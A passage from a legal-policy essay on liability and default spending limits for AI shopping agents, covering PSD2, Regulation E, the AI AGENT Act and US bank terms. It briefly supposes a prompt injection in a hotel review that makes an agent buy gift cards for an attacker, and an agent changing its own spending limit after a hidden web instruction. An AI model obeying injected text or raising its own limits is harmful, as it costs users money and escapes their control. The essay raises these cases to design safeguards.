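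Businesses face a harsher rule for wire transfers and other commercial payment orders. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. The bank must also have complied with any written instruction from the customer restricting the orders it may accept, so a company that gives its bank a written limit for its agent can shift the loss to the bank if the bank pays more. Consumer law should be amended to provide a very similar protection.

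### Overspending under EU payment law

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) still governs Ana's payment in euros. The Payment Services Regulation that would replace it is not yet in force. The Council adopted its position on the regulation by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, but the European Parliament still had to vote, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The regulation would apply 21 months after entering into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Clifford Chance, in *Impact of PSD3* (2026), expected it to apply in the first half of 2028, but assumed publication by early summer 2026.

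Article 64 of PSD2 treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. PSD2 has no equivalent of the American exclusion for people to whom the payer gave her card, so Ana can argue that she consented only to payments of up to €400. The bank can reply that the agreed form of consent was the use of her card details and any authentication, and that her private instructions to software are irrelevant. The Directive does not cover representation by an AI agent, so a court would probably turn to national rules on authority. Ana's argument is reasonable, but it is far from certain to succeed.

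Who pays could then depend on the authentication rule. Under Article 74(2), a payer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment if her bank did not require strong customer authentication, unless she acted fraudulently. If the airline or its payment provider failed to accept such authentication, it must reimburse Ana's bank. A €900 card payment is too large for the EU exemptions for small and low-risk payments, so the bank should normally have asked for authentication. But a missing check does not make an authorised payment unauthorised, so Ana still has to win the argument about consent.

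If a customer's agent passed the bank's authentication check itself, using a password and codes she had given it, Article 74(2) of PSD2 does not protect her. The bank might also accuse her of gross negligence with her credentials. If it proved this, she would bear the whole loss, without the €50 limit that PSD2 sets for many payments with a lost, stolen or misappropriated card.

Article 76 may suit Ana better because it covers payments she did authorise. It entitles her to a refund of a payment made by or through the seller if her authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the amount exceeded what she could reasonably have expected, given her previous spending and the circumstances. She must request the refund within eight weeks. If her authorisation was the general permission she gave when she stored her card, it did not specify an exact amount, and her €400 limit shows what she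 expected. The bank would answer that the exact amount, €900, was specified when the agent placed the order. Article 76 still comes closer than any other existing EU payment rule to protecting a user from an authorised agent's overspending.

In Europe or the United States, Ana may still have to pay the fare even after a full refund. The bank may recover the money from the airline through the card system, and if the contract binds her, the airline can then demand the fare from her directly.

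### Agent error, manipulation and badly chosen settings

The provider should normally pay if the agent malfunctioned, but that changes if an outsider caused the purchase or Ana entered the wrong limit.

Suppose a prompt injection in a hotel review makes Ana's agent buy €900 of gift cards for the attacker. The attacker is liable first but will be hard to find. Between Ana and the provider, the provider should pay, since it can test the agent against such attacks and she cannot. Insurance is harder to arrange than for ordinary errors because a single hidden instruction could affect thousands of users on the same day, so an insurer could not rely on losses occurring independently. Unless providers capped the total their customers' agents could spend at suspicious sellers, an insurer would probably limit its cover.

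US payment law may treat such fraud differently for credit and debit cards. Under the CFPB's comment on credit cards, a transaction is unauthorised if someone obtained the card, or otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud. An attacker who controls Ana's agent through hidden text arguably initiates the transaction through fraud. The CFPB's comment on debit cards refers only to a person who obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. If the agent kept the card details and made the payment itself, the attacker never obtained them, so Ana would have a weaker case if she used a debit card.

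A user who chooses a bad setting should generally bear the resulting loss. If Ana mistypes her limit as €4,000, as the employee in the earlier example did, the loss should be hers unless the provider's screen misled her, for example by showing a monthly limit where she expected a limit per purchase. Providers could still prevent many such errors easily by asking users to confirm a limit far above their usual spending.

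When the user and the provider are both at fault, they should share the loss. If Ana ignored a warning that her agent had a fault and kept it running for a week, a court could reduce her claim against the provider. It should not reduce the claim merely because she failed to supervise each purchase, since she bought the agent to avoid that work.

### Proving the limit and its breach

A person who makes a claim normally has to prove the facts behind it. To recover from the provider, Ana would have to show that a €400 limit was in force when the agent bought the ticket and that the purchase exceeded it. The airline's confirmation proves the price, but the best evidence of the limit is in the logs of the provider, which has an interest in the outcome.

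The law should therefore require the provider to keep a dated history of the settings and give the user a copy. If the provider cannot produce the history, a court should accept the user's account unless there is good reason to doubt it. A provider that claims the user raised the limit in a chat message should have to prove it. Goodwin advises providers to record what the user reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. He considers a checkbox or voice prompt inadequate.

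Consumers are in a stronger position against banks. US statutes on debit and credit cards require the bank or card issuer to prove that a payment was authorised. But the bank may only have to prove that Ana gave her agent the card and permission to use it, not that she allowed it to spend $900. In the EU, Article 72 of PSD2 requires the bank to prove that it authenticated and correctly recorded a disputed payment, and a record that someone used the card does not necessarily prove consent. Under Article 76, the bank may require the payer to prove that she meets the conditions for a refund.

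Banks often lack the information to dispute whether an agent exceeded its limit. In November 2026, a panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large US banks, discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated to software. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. It adds that a shopping task could give software access to more of a bank account than the purchase needs. A New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

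That position fits the evidence, because the provider has the instruction and the bank has only the payment. It would be less clear-cut if banks also received the limits. PYMNTS's *Fed’s Waller Says AI Shopping Changes What Banks Need to Authenticate* (2026) describes banks having to add another layer to the usual check that a person is allowed to pay. But even with a signed limit attached to the payment, Ana's bank could not tell whether a €350 ticket was to the right city, so the provider would still be the only company that could explain that purchase.

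## Who should set the defaults, and who may change them

Suppose Ana installs her agent, stores her card and never opens the settings. She hasn't set a €400 limit, so either the law or the provider has to supply one. Contract theorists have long disagreed about how to choose the terms that apply when the parties haven't specified any, and their theories lead to different limits for Ana.

### Three theories of default rules

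The traditional theory picks the term most parties would have chosen if they had discussed it, so most people don't have to write their own. There is a little evidence of what users would choose. In Yan's experiment, most people who wrote their own rules told the assistant to ask before spending money. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* cites a Visa survey in which only 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments. Both findings suggest a low limit, but neither gives an amount, and the survey includes many people who would never install a purchasing agent. If a better survey found that most actual users want a limit of €400 per purchase, the theory would make that Ana's default.

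In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ayres and Gertner showed why lawmakers might deliberately choose a default term that most parties would dislike. If one party knows more than the other and gains by keeping quiet, an unattractive default gives it a reason to disclose what it knows. They call this a penalty default. One of their examples is US sales law, under which a court can fill in a reasonable price if the contract omits one, but will generally not enforce a contract that omits the quantity. The default quantity is in effect zero, so the parties have to state a number.

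The equivalent for Ana is a default of €0. Her agent could buy nothing until she entered a figure, so a provider that wants its product to work on the first day would have to ask her for one. A variant could push the provider to disclose what it knows and she doesn't, such as how often its limits fail. For example, the provider might have to pay for every unwanted purchase unless it had shown her its tested error rate before she chose a limit. Providers would look for ways around such rules. If they could fill in €1,000 in advance and let her click "next", the €0 default would reveal nothing about the limit she wants, so the box would have to start empty.

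Dagan and Heller's *The Choice Theory of Contracts* (2017) argues that contract law should support people's self-determination, which includes leaving them room to change their plans. The book is not about AI agents, but its theory suggests that the price of a purchase matters less than how long it commits the user. A default based on this theory might let the agent spend up to €400 at a time without asking, but require it to ask before making any long commitment.

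| What the agent finds | Most users' choice: €400 per purchase | Penalty default: €0 until Ana sets a limit | Self-determination: €400, with approval for larger or long commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A €350 flight she can cancel | Buys it | Cannot buy | Buys it |
| A subscription at €9.99 a month for 24 months (€239.76) | Signs up | Cannot sign up | Asks Ana |
| A non-refundable €900 ticket | Cannot buy | Cannot buy | Asks Ana |

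Users discover a limit that is too low more easily than one that is too high, which the first theory doesn't take into account. Suppose 70 of 100 users want a limit of €400 and 30 want €100. A default of €400 suits the majority, but the other 30 may learn of it only when the agent wastes €350. If the default is €100, the 70 soon have a purchase refused and raise the limit in a minute or two. This supports a default of around €100 per purchase, the statutory default suggested earlier. It prompts many users to choose their own limit but, unlike a default of €0, lets the agent buy groceries on the first day. The requirement to ask about long commitments is worth adding, because a user may never notice a subscription that costs €9.99 a month.

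### Legislature, regulator, provider or parties

Unlike the others, a legislature can bind an airline or a bank that has no contract with Ana's provider, but it is slow to revise numerical limits. A regulator can move faster, as the Reserve Bank of India did with its limit on recurring payments, but it has to be willing to act. According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, US federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach.

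Providers have the best data on how their agents fail, and they can change a default quickly. But they may also profit from a high spending limit, because a provider that earns a commission on each sale loses the commission whenever the limit blocks a purchase. Consumers don't negotiate software terms, so users and providers won't set the limit together, though in theory they could.

The legislature should decide what legal effect a limit has and which protections nobody can waive, since those rules affect third parties and should rarely change. A regulator should set and revise the default amounts. Providers could preset a lower amount but not a higher one, and the user could raise or lower it.

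### The AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051), a U.S. Senate bill, would give much of this work to a regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It appears to have gone no further, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

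The bill would let people appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, book travel or manage accounts for them, and large online platforms would have to admit any that were registered with the FTC. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* reports that the June discussion draft defined a large platform as one with more than 50 million monthly US users. An airline's own website may well fall below that threshold, so the bill might cover a ticket like Ana's only if her agent bought it through a large marketplace. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not address agents that operate the user's browser and appear to the platform as the user, as many shopping agents do.

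S. 5051 would have the FTC set standardised delegation terms and access rules for particular sectors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office, which explains the June draft, describes a narrower, optional power. The FTC "may" write special terms on an agent's scope of access in specific commercial settings, taking account of privacy, financial security and personal safety. Either version seems broad enough to allow a default spending limit on, say, travel bookings, but neither description mentions spending limits.

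An agent may not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must use the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and it needs the user's express, specific and revocable consent before it passes the user's authority to another agent. Under the June draft, no contract can waive or limit these duties, and Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that nobody can waive the duties in S. 5051.

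If this were the law where Ana lives, her €400 limit would be a direction, and an agent that spent €900 would breach its duty regardless of the provider's terms. She could still raise the limit, because a new figure would be a new direction. The bill combines a mandatory duty to obey with limits the user chooses, which is a good model for other legislatures.

Enforcement is the weaker part. A user can complain to the FTC, which can seek civil penalties for each user affected and remove a provider from the register. The summary of the June draft mentions no right for the user to sue, so the FTC could fine Ana's provider without getting her €900 back. A provider certified by a recognised body would also be presumed to have complied, although others could rebut that presumption.

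The June draft would require the FTC to work with other agencies, including the CFPB and the Treasury, to develop proposals against harm that AI agents cause through "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". The mandate covers only harm to businesses and the government, so it would include an airline left with an empty seat but not a passenger left with an unwanted ticket. The FTC would only have to produce proposals, so the mandate by itself would not change anyone's rights.

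The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the bill does not settle when an agent can bind its user under agency, contract, payment or electronic transactions law. It also does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an authenticated agent acts without authority. In the firm's example, a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a much more expensive room than the user expected.

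The June draft would override state law only where the two conflict, so the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act would still apply and still leave Ana with the uncertainties it creates. Congress could fill the gap fairly easily by making a spending limit binding on any platform that receives it through a protocol for delegating limited authority. The bill already has NIST identify or develop such protocols.

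### Raising or removing a limit

In *Regulating Opt-Out* (2012), Ayres later named the rules for departing from a default "altering rules". These rules matter as much as the default itself, because a €100 limit protects Ana very little if it disappears when she clicks "enable full features".

A default works poorly when the company that administers the opt-out profits when people opt out, as US overdraft rules show. Since 2010, banks have needed a customer's consent before charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) describes how banks, which earned a great deal from those fees, persuaded many customers to consent, including many who overdrew often.

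Lowering a limit should take one click and apply at once. Raising one should be a separate choice, made outside installation and checkout. The user should have to type the new amount and be shown the most she could lose in a month. If the standing limit is €400, approving a single €900 ticket should not change it, because otherwise one emergency would permanently expand the agent's powers.

A waiting period before a higher limit takes effect would give Ana time to reconsider. Britain's gambling regulator requires online operators to apply a lower deposit limit as soon as possible, but to wait 24 hours and ask again before applying a higher one. For a purchasing agent, the delay would cause little inconvenience, since Ana could still approve an urgent ticket individually. The delay is probably unnecessary for small increases, such as from €100 to €150.

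The agent must never be able to change the limit. An agent that can operate Ana's browser may also be able to open her settings and change the limit there, perhaps following a hidden instruction on a web page. The provider should therefore require the user to confirm any change on a device or through a channel that the agent cannot control. That rule should be mandatory, since no user gains anything by waiving it.

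Ana should be free to set the limit as high as €20,000, but she should have to enter a number rather than remove the limit altogether. Entering one takes almost no effort, and it lets her see how much she is risking and gives the seller a figure to check. Whatever the limit, the agent should still need her approval for acts that a spending limit does not cover, such as releasing a legal claim.

### Negotiated agreements and standard terms

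Two companies negotiating a framework agreement can manage without most of these safeguards. They can choose their own definition of an unexpected outcome from the ELI–UNCITRAL draft, set a price for the risk and have lawyers check the terms. If Ana's consultancy agrees to pay for everything its agent orders in return for a 5% discount, a court has little reason to interfere.

As a consumer, Ana accepts whatever terms appear on the screen. In the EU, the Unfair Contract Terms Directive (93/13/EEC) protects her against unfair terms she did not negotiate individually. Under Article 3, such a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to her detriment. An unfair term does not bind her.

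The EU's Court of Justice explained how to apply this test in *Aziz* (2013), a case about a Spanish mortgage. A national court should compare the term with the rules that would apply if the contract did not cover the issue. It should also ask whether a fair seller could reasonably assume that the consumer would have accepted the term in individual negotiations.

Suppose the provider's terms make Ana pay for all purchases, "including any above your limits". This clause is probably unfair, because without it she could normally claim compensation for software that failed to follow its own settings, and she would be very unlikely to give up that claim in a negotiation. A court would be less likely to review the limit itself, because the Directive exempts clearly worded terms that define the main subject of the contract.

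*Aziz* gives legislators another reason to enact defaults. Even when a company's standard terms replace a statutory default, the default remains the benchmark for judging whether those terms are fair. If a statute made providers liable for overspending unless the parties agreed otherwise, a provider could still offer a consumer different terms, but it would have to justify the difference.

The Directive does not protect businesses, although a three-person consultancy has no more influence over a large provider's terms than a consumer has. German courts also review standard terms between businesses, though they apply a somewhat lighter test. Other countries could introduce similar review for small firms that use AI agents.

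### Bank terms on losses from AI agents

In autumn 2026 several large US banks changed their standard terms or policies to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), citing a TechCrunch report, lists Citi, PNC and Citizens, which followed similar announcements by JPMorgan and Bank of America. Under Citi's new terms, a customer who gives a third-party AI tool access to her account is responsible for what the tool does, and for what hackers do if they steal her login details from it.

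Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced new terms effective 24 November. In its summary, the bank tells customers that it "may" treat requests from an AI tool as if they came from the customer, and that anyone who keeps using its online services accepts the change. The agreement itself is harsher, judging by the passages quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026). An agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank does not monitor for manipulated instructions, and customers must keep proof that they revoked an agent's access. These provisions apply "subject to applicable law or regulation".

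The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it, so a bank cannot make an unauthorised transfer authorised just by labelling it that way. How the new terms affect a consumer's debit account therefore depends on what went wrong.

If Ana's agent overspends, Regulation E already leaves her with the loss, so the terms change little. They matter more if a thief steals her details from the agent's provider. She gave her details to the provider, not to the thief, so she has a good argument that the transfer was unauthorised and that the bank must bear most of the loss. A term that puts the whole loss on her is probably unenforceable. Business customers have much less protection. Faisal reports that Wells Fargo's agreement expressly excludes business accounts from the consumer liability rules.

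An unenforceable term can still harm customers. A customer who reads that she uses an agent "AT YOUR OWN RISK" may never ask for the refund she is owed. If she asks and the bank refuses, she may have to pursue the claim alone in arbitration, which few people would do for $900. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) requires arbitration for most disputes and waives class actions, and neither clause appears in the bank's list of changes for November.

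The banks have reasonable arguments too, since they neither choose the agent nor see its instructions. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, which is effectively a confirmation rule. But Albu also reports that lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more, so banks have a commercial reason to discourage agents, apart from any concern about safety.

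According to Inteligencia, customers who use Citi's own agents do not take on the added liability. Provider liability would require this exemption, since Citi supplies those agents, though it looks like favouritism and may push customers towards the bank's product. The arrangement is unfair to customers who use other agents, because they bear the loss even if the bank could have prevented it.

A better term, as proposed earlier, would let the customer register a spending limit for her agent and make the bank liable for payments above it. In May, Wells Fargo already had tools that let customers restrict what some human representatives may do with an account. It now reserves the right to require registration of AI agents, and it could record the spending limit at registration.

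### California's scrutiny of the bank terms

PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining banks' policies on AI agents. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was looking into whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers. No California agency appears to have published a statement about the inquiry, and an inquiry does not establish that the banks broke the law.

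The state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI), says it oversees banks and acts against "unlawful, unfair, deceptive, and abusive" practices (DFPI, 2026). DFPI's *EAC Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that a recent state law, SB 825, clarified its power to act against such practices by licensees that had been exempt from parts of the consumer protection statute.

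The DFPI's power over the largest banks is less certain. Wells Fargo, Citi, JPMorgan and Bank of America run their main banks under national charters, and federal law largely reserves their supervision to a federal agency. SB 825 does not obviously help, because it concerns companies with state licences. But in *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), the US Supreme Court allowed a state attorney general to enforce state law against national banks in court, so California's attorney general may be in a stronger position than the DFPI.

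Under federal consumer finance law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Banks can argue that customers could avoid the injury by not using agents, or by giving an agent a separate account with little money in it. That argument is reasonable for overspending, but it is weaker when a provider is hacked, because customers cannot inspect the provider's security. It is weaker still if a bank's terms lead customers to believe they have lost a right that the law does not let them waive.

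California would therefore do better to focus on hacking and misleading wording than to challenge every term that makes customers responsible for their agents. Even if it got all those terms removed, Ana would still face the gaps in Regulation E.

### The case for and against statutory defaults

Critics of statutory defaults can point to the AI AGENT Act, which would have platforms admit agents through a special interface even though many agents already use the same web pages as people. Under the June draft, the FTC would have up to 180 days to evaluate a registered agent, and a provider might release several new versions in that time. A large company can afford the wait and the lawyers, but a start-up might run out of money. Dirk Staudenmayer had a similar concern about the European Law Institute's consumer rules, that rigid obligations could hold back innovation.

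Companies can also write good terms without a statute. American Express combines its protection for purchases by AI agents with spending limits and merchant preferences that the cardholder sets, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. If customers value this, other issuers will have to match it, and they may find better solutions than a legislator would. A statute passed now might lock in a confirmation screen or a €100 limit that looks outdated in three years.

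These are strong objections to detailed mandatory rules, but they are much weaker against a default amount, which any user can change and a regulator can revise. If a provider's customers want €400 instead, the only burden is the minute each of them spends changing the default. Staudenmayer's warning is a good reason to keep the mandatory part short, for example by limiting it to the rule that an agent may not raise its own limit.

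Freedom of contract is also a weak argument where one side never makes a choice. Madrian and Shea, in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), studied a US company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. Many kept both the preset contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen. Pensions involve far more money than most online purchases, so people are unlikely to examine a shopping agent's settings more closely.

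These users will have a default whether or not a legislature acts. Without legislation, the provider's preset determines how much the agent can spend, and the bank's standard terms determine who bears the loss. Competition corrects those terms only slowly, because users rarely compare them before something goes wrong. With a low statutory limit, people who never open the settings at least have a limit that wasn't chosen by a company with an interest in their spending.
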